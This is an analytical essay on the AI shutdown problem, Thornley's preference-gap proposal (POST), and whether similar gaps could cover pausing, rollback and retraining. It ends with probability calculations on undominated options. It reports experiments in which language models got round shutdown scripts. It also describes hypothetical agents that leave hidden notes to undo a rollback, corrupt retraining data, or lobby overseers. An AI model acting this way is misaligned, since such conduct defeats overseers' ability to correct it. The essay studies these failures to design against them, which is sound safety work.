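# Coherence and usefulness of agents with many simultaneous preference gaps

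## What is a preference gap, and how could it keep an agent from resisting shutdown?

A preference gap is a lack of preference between two options that remains when one of them gets slightly better or worse. Philosophers have long discussed such gaps in people. For example, someone may have no preference between careers as an accountant and a clown, and still have none if one of the salaries rises by a dollar. More recently, the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed deliberately building gaps into AI agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. The worry is that a capable agent will resist when its overseers try to switch it off. If the agent has no preference about when it shuts down, it has no reason to use resources to change when that happens.

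### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out the problem in *Corrigibility* in the form that most later work uses. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button and looked for a goal that would make it shut down when the programmers press the button, never try to prevent or cause a press, build only helpers that also obey the button, and otherwise do its work. This is difficult because an agent can achieve almost any goal better while it is running. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't deliver it if someone turns the robot off, so the robot's goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

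An obvious repair is to reward shutdown. The designers score the agent on its task if nobody presses the button, and give it a fixed score c for shutting down if somebody does. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its possible scores weighted by their probabilities. To see what goes wrong, suppose that finishing the task is worth 10, interfering with the button uses up resources worth 1, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press it.

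| Action | Chance of a press | Score if nobody presses | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 10 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Try to prevent a press | 0.1 | 9 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Try to cause a press | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

If c is below 7.75, preventing the press has the highest expected utility. If c is above 10.25, the agent does best by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Soares and colleagues proved in general that, for any such manipulation that uses up some utility, a low enough reward makes the agent prevent the press and a high enough reward makes it cause one. The safe range between the two thresholds narrows as interference uses up less utility, and when it uses up none, only c = 10 is safe. The range also shifts with the value of the task. If the work turns out to be worth 20, an agent with c = 10 goes back to preventing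 the press.

Designers could try to keep c balanced automatically, and Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, has proposed a way to do this. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sees some promise in the idea but points out that Soares and colleagues themselves found several ways such agents fail to be shutdownable.

Some experiments suggest that AI systems resist shutdown, though the evidence is thin. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all from 2025) got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72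 per cent for Grok 4. Thorstad thinks these results are weak evidence about catastrophe, and gives good reasons: nothing harmful was at stake, the experimenters had told the models to finish the task, and researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Still, an unfinished set of maths problems was enough to produce the behaviour. Researchers continue to build tests for it, including *ShutdownMod* (2026), which can turn any run of an agent into a shutdown evaluation.

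### Preference, indifference and gaps

In *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so saying what an AI system prefers makes no claim about its inner life. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X when offered the two. It lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y.

An agent that lacks a preference between two options may be indifferent or may have a preference gap. If it is indifferent, any improvement or worsening of either option creates a preference. For example, nobody cares which of two identical envelopes they get when each holds three dollar bills, but if either envelope gets a fourth bill, everybody takes that one. If the agent has a preference gap, a small improvement can leave it still without a preference. For example, there are salaries at which a person has no preference between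 working as an accountant and working as a clown, and an extra dollar for one job doesn't create one. Preferences are incomplete if they contain at least one gap and complete if they contain none.

The same pattern can arise with three ice creams. Suppose someone reliably takes mint choc chip over plain mint, but when offered pistachio and either of the mints, they sometimes take the pistachio and sometimes the mint. The chocolate chips make the mint better without making it better than pistachio.

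This person's choices can't be described by giving each flavour a single utility number and saying that the person reliably takes whichever flavour has the higher one. Mint choc chip would need a higher number than mint. Pistachio would need the same number as mint, since otherwise the person would reliably take one of them, and it would need the same number as mint choc chip for the same reason. But then mint and mint choc chip would have equal numbers, which contradicts the first requirement.

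Giving each option two numbers can represent a preference gap. If pistachio scores 3 and 0, mint 1 and 1, and mint choc chip 2 and 2, and a person prefers one flavour to another only when it scores higher on both, then they prefer mint choc chip to mint but have a preference gap between pistachio and each of the other two. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe decision analysis methods that work roughly this way. These methods compare options from two points of view and leave a pair unranked where the two strongly disagree. The typical model gives each option only one number, and so assumes from the start that preferences are complete.

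Cailloux and Destercke cite an experiment that bears on whether people's preferences are complete. It compared two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. When 104 people were asked to choose between them, 48 per cent took the full clean-up. Another 170 people were asked for the figure that would make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 12 per cent gave answers implying that they ranked the full clean-up higher. A settled preference should not depend on how the question is asked. The experiment did not apply the small-improvement test, though, so it is better evidence that people lack firm rankings than that they have preference gaps in the exact sense used here.

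An agent that assigns one number to each option can choose the option with the highest number. An agent with gaps needs some other rule, and the usual minimum is that it never chooses an option when it prefers another available one. The options this rule allows are called undominated. If the shop has all three flavours, pistachio and mint choc chip are both undominated, but plain mint is not, because the agent prefers mint choc chip to it. If the shop runs out of mint choc chip, mint becomes undominated.

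### Complete preferences and the button

An AI agent's options are usually whole futures. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one possible life of the agent. An agent seldom knows exactly what will follow from an action, so in practice it chooses between lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs.

To be useful, an agent that makes money for its owner must prefer a long life in which it makes $2 to an equally long life in which it makes $1. Suppose the agent's preferences are complete, so that having no preference between two lives means being indifferent between them. If it is indifferent between the $1 life and some short life that ends in early shutdown, it prefers the $2 life to the short one. If it is instead indifferent between the $2 life and the same short life, it prefers the short life to the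 $1 life. So the agent can be indifferent between the short life and at most one of the long lives, and with the other it has a preference between shutting down early and shutting down late.

The more finely an agent with complete preferences discriminates, the more preferences it has between short and long lives. Thornley describes an agent that discovers facts and ranks its short lives by how many it finds, from 0 to 5, and its long lives likewise. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, each short life can tie with at most one long life, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 pairs and must have one in at least 30. It has no stake in the time of shutdown only when two lives tie, and one more fact discovered in either life would break the tie.

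A preference about shutdown need not lead to action, so Thornley also proves a theorem that connects the two. It applies to agents that look at least one step ahead, want better chances of whatever they prefer, do not mind tampering with the button as such, and meet some further technical conditions. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the button unpressed, and reliably try to cause one if it prefers the button pressed. A separate result shows that an agent that is even minimally patient, meaning that it will sometimes give up a little now for more later, will in some cases accept an earlier loss to control the button later. The more patient it is, the bigger the loss it will accept. Exact indifference does not solve the problem. Thornley shows that an agent indifferent between shutting down at some point and carrying on still has an incentive to prevent the shutdown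 in some cases and to cause it in others.

Thorstad does not challenge most of these conditions but objects to how people use the theorem. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may do harm, so an agent that gives some weight to human wishes may well prefer to comply once it hears the request. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would like to eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. Thornley's case rests on the difficulty of training an agent that always does what people want, and Thorstad answers that imperfect obedience is far from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. Fundamentally, they disagree about how badly training could go wrong, which no theorem about preferences can settle. Thorstad's reply relies on the agent having learned roughly the right values, while Thornley wants an approach that would still work if it had not.

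### Preferences only between same-length trajectories

Thornley proposes replacing completeness with a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Under POST, the agent has preferences between many trajectories with the same shutdown time and none between trajectories with different shutdown times. For the fact-finding agent, all 36 pairs of one short life and one long life become preference gaps. The agent still ranks its short lives from 0 facts to 5, and ranks its long lives the same way.

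The rankings that remain are supposed to make the agent useful. Whenever shutdown comes, the agent prefers to have discovered more facts by then, so it has reason to work well in the meantime. The gaps are supposed to make it willing to be shut down. Interfering with a shutdown normally uses at least some time or computing power, and an agent that does not prefer later shutdowns to earlier ones gets nothing it wants in exchange. Under POST, the agent does not prefer even a long life with five million discovered facts to a short life with none. If it were merely indifferent between a long life and a short one, adding a single fact to the long life would make it prefer that life.

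Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, responds to the objection that an agent without a preference chooses at random, and so would resist shutdown some of the time. He argues that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between a certain early shutdown and a certain late one, because it should assign some probability to each whatever it does. From POST and some further conditions, he derives Neutrality, the property that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between shutdown times. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have since trained small agents in simulated grid worlds towards this kind of behaviour. Thorstad objects that such agents perform worse, because running for longer is often worthwhile for the work it allows.

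### The money pump

An older objection, that the agent can be money-pumped, applies to gaps of every kind. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse by its own preferences than what it had or could have kept. The simplest one for gaps needs three options: A, B, and a slightly worse version of A, written A−. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between A and B and another between B and A−. It starts with A. Someone offers to trade B for A, and the agent may accept because it does not prefer A to B. Someone then offers A− for B, and the agent may accept again. It now has A−, when it could have kept A.

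A POST agent has this pattern of preferences. Let A be a shutdown at noon with five facts discovered, B a shutdown at midnight with five, and A− a shutdown at noon with four. The agent is willing to trade A for B and then B for A−, which leaves it with one fact fewer than it started with.

An agent with complete preferences is safe from this. If it is willing to trade A for B, it likes B at least as much as A. It therefore likes B more than A− and refuses the second trade.

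The agent with gaps may, however, turn down either offer, and if it decides each trade by tossing a fair coin, it ends up with A− only a quarter of the time. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, grants that this makes the pump a poor scheme for an exploiter, but argues that the agent still has a problem. Knowingly accepting both trades is irrational, since the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. If its preferences are rational, one of the two choices must be irrational. It can't be the later one, because A is no longer available by then and the agent does not prefer B to A−. So it must be irrational to give up A, even though the agent does not prefer A to B. Gustafsson builds on this to defend completeness as a requirement of rationality. The weakest step may be the claim that, at the later choice, the agent should ignore what it has already turned down.

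Writers on AI safety used arguments of this kind to predict that sufficiently capable agents will maximise expected utility, which they can do only if their preferences are complete. They reasoned that such agents will not throw away things they value, and that agents that do not maximise expected utility are liable to do so. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is an influential statement of the general idea. If the prediction is right, POST faces a serious problem, because the agents most able to evade shutdown would also be the least likely to have preference gaps.

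Not everyone accepts this argument. Bales examines it in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* and favours using several different models of advanced AI. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* goes further, arguing that none of the theorems cited for the prediction shows that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid such losses. It traces the three-option pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang and argues that an agent can escape it by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

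### More than one gap

Overseers may permanently shut an agent down, but they may also pause it, roll it back to an earlier state, or retrain it to behave differently. Soares and colleagues used the shutdown button only as a small model of correction in general. They call an agent that cooperates with correction "corrigible", and such an agent must tolerate attempts to alter it as well as to turn it off.

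POST allows an agent to resist retraining. Suppose two trajectories end at the same moment, but overseers retrain the agent in only one of them. Because the shutdown times match, POST permits the agent to prefer the trajectory without retraining and to spend resources to bring it about. The natural remedy is to add a preference gap between these trajectories too, and further gaps for pausing and rollback. A single gap over shutdown times may be manageable, but with all four kinds it is much less clear that the agent would still have enough preferences to be useful, or that a rule that protects it from the three-option pump would continue to work.

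## What would gaps for pausing, rollback and retraining have to cover?

POST groups an agent's possible trajectories by the time of shutdown and allows preferences only within a group. Designers who also want gaps for pausing, rollback and retraining could group trajectories by their intervention record, a list of when the overseers shut down, paused, rolled back or retrained the agent. Under this extended condition, the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories with the same record and none between trajectories with different records. POST is the special case in which the record contains only the shutdown time.

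Suppose the overseers pause the fact-finding agent from noon to 2 p.m. and shut it down at midnight. Among lives with that same pause and shutdown, the agent still prefers finding five facts to finding four. But no number of extra facts would make it prefer a life without the pause to one with it.

Thornley's proof of Neutrality seems to still work if records replace shutdown times. It assumes that an agent with no preference among several lotteries won't give anything up to shift probability between them. In his example, an ice cream shop picks each customer's flavour by spinning a wheel, and a customer with no preference among the flavours won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the spin. The proof splits each lottery into parts, one for each shutdown time, and applies the assumption to those parts. Nothing in it depends on the parts corresponding to shutdown times, so it works just as well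 with one part for each record. The agent would then never give anything up to shift probability between records. However, one assumption becomes more demanding, because the proof only compares actions that leave the same set of records possible, and there are far more records than shutdown times.

Nobody seems to have published the condition in this form, and most of what follows from it for pauses, rollbacks and retraining is extrapolation from Thornley's definitions. The closest published proposal is in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024), which says general-purpose assistants should behave like tools, serving whatever goal the user sets without trying to influence the choice of goal. An obvious design, in which the assistant maximises its total reward over time and the reward depends on the current context, such as the user's latest instruction, can give it a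 reason to influence that choice. If easy instructions earn three points a step and hard ones earn one, the assistant gains by talking the user into giving easy instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see the shutdown problem as a case of this, since shutdown moves the agent into a context that yields no reward.

Their remedy is to group trajectories by their schedule of contexts, meaning which contexts occur and when each takes effect. The assistant ranks all trajectories within a schedule and has preference gaps between schedules. It therefore works hard at whatever the user asks for, with no reliable tendency to seek out some contexts over others. Thornley takes up the idea in a footnote and suggests that conditions like POST could be useful wherever designers want preferences within contexts but not between them.

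A schedule of contexts resembles a record of interventions. Retraining gives the agent a new goal, much as a new instruction does, and a pause is a stretch without reward. Rollback fits less well, because it changes what the agent remembers. Training might also be harder. Thornley's method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same shutdown time over a run of episodes it can't remember, so that it learns to vary its choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that this method may not work for switches of context. Retraining looks especially awkward, because once trainers have retrained an agent, they no longer have the agent that made the first choice. They would probably have to simulate the retraining instead.

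### Pauses

Thornley measures a trajectory's length in timesteps, each consisting of a state and an action. An agent takes no actions during a pause, so it is unclear whether paused time counts toward that length. Suppose the fact-finding agent starts at 9 a.m., takes one step an hour, and finds one fact per step until its archive closes at 6 p.m.

| What the overseers do | Steps taken | Time from start to shutdown | Facts found |
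| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shut it down at 5 p.m. | 8 | 8 hours | 8 |
| Pause it from noon to 2 p.m., shut it down at 5 p.m. | 6 | 8 hours | 6 |
| Pause it from noon to 2 p.m., shut it down at 7 p.m. | 8 | 10 hours | 7 |

If length means the number of steps, the unpaused life is as long as the one that ends at 7 p.m., and POST allows the agent to prefer eight facts to seven. If length means calendar time, the unpaused life is as long as the paused one that ends at 5 p.m., and POST allows the agent to prefer eight facts to six. The agent has a reason to resist the pause under either definition, so the record has to list the pause itself.

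Calendar time is probably a better measure of a life's length than the number of steps. A real agent may take one step in a second and spend an hour on the next. If the record counted steps, two eight-step lives would have the same record even if one lasted a morning and the other a week, and the agent could resist shutdown to get the week. Calendar time has a smaller weakness. Overseers can slow an agent to a tenth of its speed without stopping it, and unless the record includes the change of speed, the agent can prefer the faster life and resist being slowed.

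A pause that never ends is a problem for POST even if we ignore records. Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal, and treats never receiving the signal as one more possible length. An agent paused forever therefore has the same length as one that runs forever, and POST allows the agent to prefer running forever to being paused forever. Overseers might well choose an indefinite pause because it is easier to reverse than a shutdown, but they would then lose the protection that the shutdown signal gives. A separate pause signal, with its own entry in the record, would restore that protection and still leave the agent free to avoid power cuts.

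### Rollbacks

In a rollback, overseers restore the agent to a saved earlier version while the outside world stays as it is. Suppose the agent starts on Monday morning. The overseers save a copy that night, restore it on Wednesday night, and shut the agent down on Friday.

It is simpler to keep the clock running and treat the week as one trajectory with a rollback in it than to restart the clock. Restarting it would make the rollback a kind of shutdown, with one trajectory ending on Wednesday and another continuing from Monday's copy. POST already gives the agent a gap between stopping on Wednesday and continuing until Friday. But the restored agent remembers Monday, so Monday would belong to both trajectories, and on Monday the agent couldn't tell which one it was in. There is also no shutdown signal on Wednesday. If the clock keeps running, the week with the rollback has the same shutdown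 time as an undisturbed week, so POST allows the agent to prefer the undisturbed week, in which it keeps two more days of learning. The record therefore needs an entry for the time of the rollback and the version that the overseers restored.

Even with this entry, the agent may have a reason to undo the effect of a rollback. If it expects one on Wednesday, it can spend Tuesday writing notes and leave them where the restored version will find them. A week with notes and a week without them have the same record, and the agent prefers whichever yields more facts. If the overseers want the old version back because the agent has learned a way around a security control, the restored version could relearn it from the notes.

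Shutdown has a similar weakness, since an agent could build a helper to carry on its work afterwards. Thornley replies that exact copies of the agent would have the same gaps. To make a capable helper without those gaps, the agent would probably need to set up a training process, which would be difficult and relatively easy to notice. That is a fair reply about helpers, but an agent could write and hide notes much more easily.

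### Whose preferences count after retraining?

Retraining changes the preferences an agent uses to rank trajectories. The agent may value facts in the morning and, after retraining, quick replies to customers in the afternoon. It isn't obvious which set of preferences we should use to judge what it does in the afternoon.

If the agent evaluates the whole day by its morning preferences, it wants its afternoon self to find plenty of facts, so it cares what the overseers retrain it to do. If it evaluates each part of the day by the preferences it has at the time, it has a reason to steer the overseers towards goals that are easy to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found this problem with rewards that depend on context. The first reading seems more natural, because the morning agent decides what to do in the morning. On both readings, a preference gap between being retrained and not being retrained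 removes the agent's reason to block retraining, but the agent still cares about the outcome of retraining.

The designers could instead say that retraining ends the trajectory, so that the afternoon agent is a different agent with its own trajectory. Thornley's proposal comes close to this.

### Is it enough to shut the agent down and then retrain it?

Thornley sets modification aside and cites Rubi Hudson's *Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024) for his reasons. Hudson regards changing an AI's goal as equivalent to shutting it down and replacing it with another AI, so an agent that accepts shutdown should accept modification too. The essay takes five requirements from the paper by Soares and colleagues and keeps one as the core of corrigibility, that the agent doesn't try to prevent its own shutdown. Hudson argues that this is the only one designers can't easily express as a ranking of final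 outcomes. Hudson treats the requirement not to create uncooperative successors as a matter of "safe exploration", in the same category as not steering an asteroid into the Earth.

Overseers could begin every intervention with a shutdown. They could shut an agent down and restart the same software later instead of pausing it, and shut it down before retraining it instead of retraining it in the middle of a task. If this works, a single preference gap over shutdown times is enough, and the agent doesn't need separate gaps for pausing, rollback and retraining.

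Thornley relies heavily on overseers being able to shut down an agent that behaves badly, retrain it and try again as often as they need to. Only POST itself has to work the first time.

The plan works for an agent whose preferences stop at its own shutdown, but it can fail for one that cares what its successor will do. Suppose an agent wants only paperclips and knows that its overseers will shut it down at noon and then retrain it. It can spend the morning making 100 paperclips or corrupting the data that the overseers plan to train on. Corrupting the data gives a 10% chance that the retraining fails and the successor makes 10,000 paperclips. That is 1,000 paperclips on average, and shutdown comes at noon either way, so POST allows the agent to prefer sabotage. The agent doesn't resist shutdown, but by then it has already interfered with its retraining. This doesn't violate Neutrality, which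 only concerns the chances of different shutdown times.

The first agent's trajectory ends at noon, so the successor's paperclips are not part of it. But the data are already corrupted at noon, and an agent can prefer that state of the world because of what it leads to.

Designers might train the agent to care about nothing that happens after its shutdown. This could work, but it would give up part of what makes POST attractive. Thornley argues that POST keeps an agent shutdownable almost whatever it prefers among trajectories of the same length, so designers don't have to get those preferences right. Making an agent unconcerned about its successor requires getting some of them right. So the argument for shutting down and then retraining is sound for some agents, but least reliable for the misaligned agents that overseers would most want to retrain.

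Extending the gaps would not give an agent every property that Soares and colleagues asked for. In Thorstad's summary, their corrigible agent tolerates correction, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct the system as it evolves. An agent with gaps between records would tolerate interventions but would have no reason to assist them. It would leave a broken pause button unrepaired, at least if it saw no value in the repair itself. Fixing the button would use up resources only to make pauses more likely, and Neutrality rules out that sort of trade. The agent would also have no general aversion to deception. It would have no reason to lie about whether it needed retraining, but it might lie to get its work done.

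Hudson would also use safe exploration to deal with manipulation, by giving the AI a preference for outcomes with low, reversible impact. A commenter on the essay asked how anyone could tell, from the physical state of the universe in a hundred years, whether an AI had manipulated a person in 2032. The reply concedes that the tools for making AI systems act in low-impact, reversible ways do not yet exist.

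### How much detail should the record contain?

A gap for retraining would discourage sabotage, or milder kinds of steering, only if the overseers recorded how the retraining turned out. Suppose the overseers will retrain the fact-finding agent at noon and shut it down at midnight, but haven't decided whether to train it for research or for answering email. The agent can leave the decision to them, or it can find one fewer fact and use that effort to lobby for research.

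| Action | Chance of research | Facts if retrained for research | Facts if retrained for email |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the decision alone | 0.5 | 15 | 5 |
| Lobby for research | 0.9 | 14 | 4 |

If the record contains only "retrained at noon", the two outcomes share a record and the agent weighs them by their probabilities. Leaving the decision alone is worth 10 facts on average and lobbying is worth 13, so the agent lobbies. If the record also names the new goal, the outcomes belong to different groups. Leaving the decision alone then gives 15 facts in one group and 5 in the other, while lobbying gives 14 and 4, so under Neutrality the agent leaves the decision alone.

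This is a strong reason to put the new goal in the record, but too much detail can destroy the preferences that make the agent useful. A model's exact goals depend on its training data, and overseers may train it on its own past work. Suppose a diligent morning yields notes on five facts and a lazy one yields notes on two. The overseers train the model on those notes, and the record identifies the resulting model exactly. The two sets of notes produce different models, so the diligent and lazy mornings always have different records. The agent therefore has no preference between them and no reason to be diligent.

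The agent still has no reason to prefer diligence if it's uncertain how many facts it will find. By chance, a diligent agent might find only two facts and a lazy one might find five, so either could lead to either model. But anyone who knows which model came out also knows how many facts went in, so within each record, diligence and laziness lead to the same number of facts.

The difficulty is that the label carries much more information about the work than a shutdown time usually does. If we know only that an agent stopped at midnight, we can infer little about whether it spent the day well, which may be why POST looks compatible with useful work. Thornley discusses an exception, in which an agent would take surviving after resisting shutdown as evidence of its own power, and so expects to make more paperclips in the long life if it resists. Neutrality then doesn't settle whether it should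 resist. He argues that such cases will rarely matter, partly because the agent would put very few resources into resisting. A record that described each retrained model in detail would make evidence of this kind much more common.

As a compromise, the overseers could draw up a short menu of retraining programmes in advance and record only which one they used. The agent would then have gaps between the programmes and no reason to lobby for any of them. It would keep its preferences between diligent and lazy mornings, since both could lead to the same programme. It might still try to influence the result within a programme, for instance by slanting the notes the overseers use as training data. The overseers could limit this by training only on data the agent has never handled. That seems the most workable form of the extension, though they would lose some of the benefit of retraining an agent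 on its own mistakes, and each programme added to the menu would increase the number of possible records.

### Giving interventions priority

Designers could also make an agent accept interventions without using gaps. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) represent each of a robot's options as a pair made up of a shutdown setting (1 for shutting down, 0 for staying on) and an ordinary act, such as issuing a refund. The robot also receives a command that tells it which setting the human wants. They look for a robot that never blocks a shutdown the human wants, never causes one the human doesn't want, and has preferences over ordinary acts that don't depend on the shutdown setting.

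A robot with a single utility number can meet these demands if it gets a bonus for the setting the human wants, and the bonus is larger than anything it could gain from its task by disobeying. If a task is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 11 is enough. But three tasks in a row can be worth 30, and the robot would give up the bonus for that. The number of tasks has no limit, so no finite bonus is always large enough, and an infinite one would erase the difference in value between good and bad work. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use two numbers in strict order. The robot first compares its options by whether they obey the command, and uses the value of the task only to break ties.

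The incomplete preferences in the paper's title come up mainly in another part of the argument, about humans who can't rank two alternatives. The paper's robot firmly prefers to obey a shutdown command, whereas a POST agent has no preference about when it shuts down.

Benavoli and colleagues' pair could become a longer list, with settings for pausing, rollback and retraining beside the one for shutdown. A robot built this way could obey an instruction to accept retraining without needing a label for the goals that result. In their model, however, the human's command is fixed before the robot acts, and the robot can't change it. If it could, and it ranked outcomes in the same way, it would count as fully obedient whether or not the human asked for retraining, and the value of its task would break the tie. A robot that expected to do less of its present task after retraining would then have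 a reason to talk the human out of it. Preference gaps between records are aimed at this incentive. Benavoli and colleagues also say that strict priority suits shutdown because "shut down" is a clear instruction, and that vaguer instructions would be much harder to handle. "Accept retraining" is vaguer, since an agent could go through the whole process while behaving in ways that help it keep its old goals.

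Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* applies a strict priority ordering to a list closer to the full one from Soares and colleagues. The agent has five separate utilities, for deferring to people, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that a more important utility always overrides a less important one. Nayebi proves that this agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game, a model in which a robot decides whether to let a human turn it off. Gaps alone would not make an agent preserve access to the switch or tell the truth.

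A partly trained AI often has a reason to avoid further training, since it can usually achieve its current goal better if it keeps that goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a method for turning nearly any goal into a version that leads the AI to accept updates. The method uses predictions of the reward the AI would get if it could prevent updates without using any resources. An AI that chooses by those predictions gains nothing by using resources to prevent updates. *Corrigibility Transformation* requires the AI to accept only changes that people request through designated channels, and an intervention record would need a similar restriction. If the record listed every retraining, regardless of who carried it out, the agent would have no reason to stop a thief from retraining it.

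## How many options stay undominated as gaps are added?

Each new kind of entry in an intervention record multiplies the number of possible records. Suppose overseers can shut an agent down at 10 times, choose among 5 pause patterns (one of which is no pause), keep its current version or restore one of 2 earlier ones, and either retrain it or not. That makes 10 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 300 records. The agent has preferences only between options with the same record, so with 300 records it may have very few preferences left.

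How much this matters depends on how many options the agent has and how its gaps are arranged. Mathematicians have known the relevant formulas for decades, but nobody seems to have applied them to AI agents with preference gaps, so the examples about intervention records are extrapolations.

### Sorting options by record

The simplest case needs three assumptions. The agent knows which record each option leads to (the number of undominated options can drop a lot when it doesn't). It ranks all the options that lead to the same record, without ties. Each option is equally likely to lead to any record, independently of the others.

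Two random options are then comparable with chance 1/N, where N is the number of records, because the second has to land in the same record as the first. Every record that contains any options has exactly one undominated option, the best one in it. Counting undominated options therefore means counting occupied records, which is the old problem of throwing balls into boxes. A given record stays empty only if all n options miss it, and the chance of that is (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. The expected number of undominated options is therefore

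N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ).

*On the statistics of random-to-top shuffles* (Clay, 2026) proves the same formula for balls and boxes as a step towards results about card shuffling. For 100 options, the formula gives the following.

| Gaps for | Records | Chance that two options are comparable | Undominated options | Undominated options alone in their record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown | 10 | 1 in 10 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
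| Shutdown and pausing | 50 | 1 in 50 | 43.4 | 13.5 |
| Shutdown, pausing and rollback | 150 | 1 in 150 | 73.2 | 51.6 |
| All four | 300 | 1 in 300 | 85.2 | 71.9 |

These are averages, but the actual numbers stay close to them. Clay's formula for the variance gives a standard deviation of about 3 for the last row.

I find the last column more worrying than the one before it.

With shutdown times alone, each undominated option is the best of about ten. With all four gaps, 72 of the 85 undominated options are undominated only because no other option shares their record. Of the 100 options, the one in which the fact-finding agent finds the fewest facts can be undominated only if it has a record to itself. The chance of that rises from about 3 in 100,000 with shutdown times alone (10 records) to 72% with all four gaps (300 records).

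With more options, the agent can rule out a larger share of them, because there can never be more undominated options than records. With 300 records, about 289 of 1,000 options are undominated, and 300 of 10,000, or 3%. Finer records let the agent rule out fewer options. If the record gave the shutdown time to the minute over a ten-hour day, there would be 600 shutdown times and 18,000 records, and the agent could rule out fewer than one of its 100 options on average. This is another reason to keep records coarse.

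### Uneven and impossible records

Real options would not spread evenly over 300 records. Most of what an agent can do on an ordinary day probably leads to the same uneventful record, with no interventions before the usual shutdown. *On the variance of the number of occupied boxes*, by Bogachev, Gnedin and Yakubovich, gives the expected number of occupied boxes when their chances are unequal as the sum of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over all boxes, where p is each box's probability. If half of all options fall in one record and the rest spread evenly over the other 299, the expected number of undominated options drops from 85 to 47. If nine tenths fall in one record, it drops to 11.

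Some combinations are also impossible, since overseers can't pause an agent they have already shut down. Suppose the shutdown times are the ends of hours 1 to 10, and the four possible pauses start at the ends of hours 2, 4, 6 and 8. Only 30 of the 50 combinations of shutdown and pause can then occur, which leaves 180 records and about 77 undominated options. The reduction is much larger when the agent has little influence over its overseers. If everything it could do leads to one of two records, it has at most two undominated options, however many records the full list contains.

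### Requiring agreement on every criterion

Gaps can also arise, as with the two-score ice creams, when one option beats another only if it is better on every criterion.

Suppose d criteria rank the options independently and without ties. For one of two options to dominate the other, the option that wins on the first criterion must also win on the other d − 1, which has probability 2^(1−d). This is 1/2 for two criteria and 1/16 for five.

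The expected number of undominated options is easiest to work out for two criteria. Line the options up from best to worst on the first criterion. Only options earlier in the line can beat a given option, and they do so if they are also better on the second criterion. So the option in place k is undominated exactly when it has the best second score among the first k options. Since the second ranking is independent of the first, the chance of this is 1/k. Adding up the chances gives

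1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which is about 5.2 for 100 options.

The same argument works for three criteria. The option in place k is now undominated if none of those ahead of it beats it on both remaining criteria. Among k options, the expected number that pass this two-criterion test is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. Each is equally likely to pass, so each one's chance is that sum divided by k. Adding up these chances for k from 1 to 100 gives an expected total of about 14.3 undominated options. The same step can be repeated for each further criterion. Jon Bentley and colleagues derived this recurrence in 1978.

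The mathematical study of this problem goes back to *On the distribution of the number of admissible points* (Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel, 1966). According to *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026), the 1966 results imply that for a fixed number of criteria d and a very large number of options n, the expected number of undominated options is close to (ln n)^(d−1)/(d−1)!. At 100 options this approximation is much too low, and it gets worse with each added criterion.

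| Criteria | Chance that two options are comparable | Undominated options out of 100 | Large-n approximation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 14.3 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 27.9 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 43.9 | 18.7 |

With enough criteria, every option is usually undominated. Ilienko and Jin prove that, for a large number of options n, this happens once the number of criteria d is well past twice the base-2 logarithm of n, which is about 13 criteria for 100 options. Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaussian to stable and back*, explain the threshold by weighing the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of options against the 2^(−d) chance that the second option in a pair beats the first on every criterion. With 100 options and 14 criteria, the expected number of such pairs is 9,900/16,384, or about 0.6. Squaring the number of options only doubles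 the number of criteria needed, so 10,000 options reach the threshold at about 27 criteria.

### What many-objective optimisation reports

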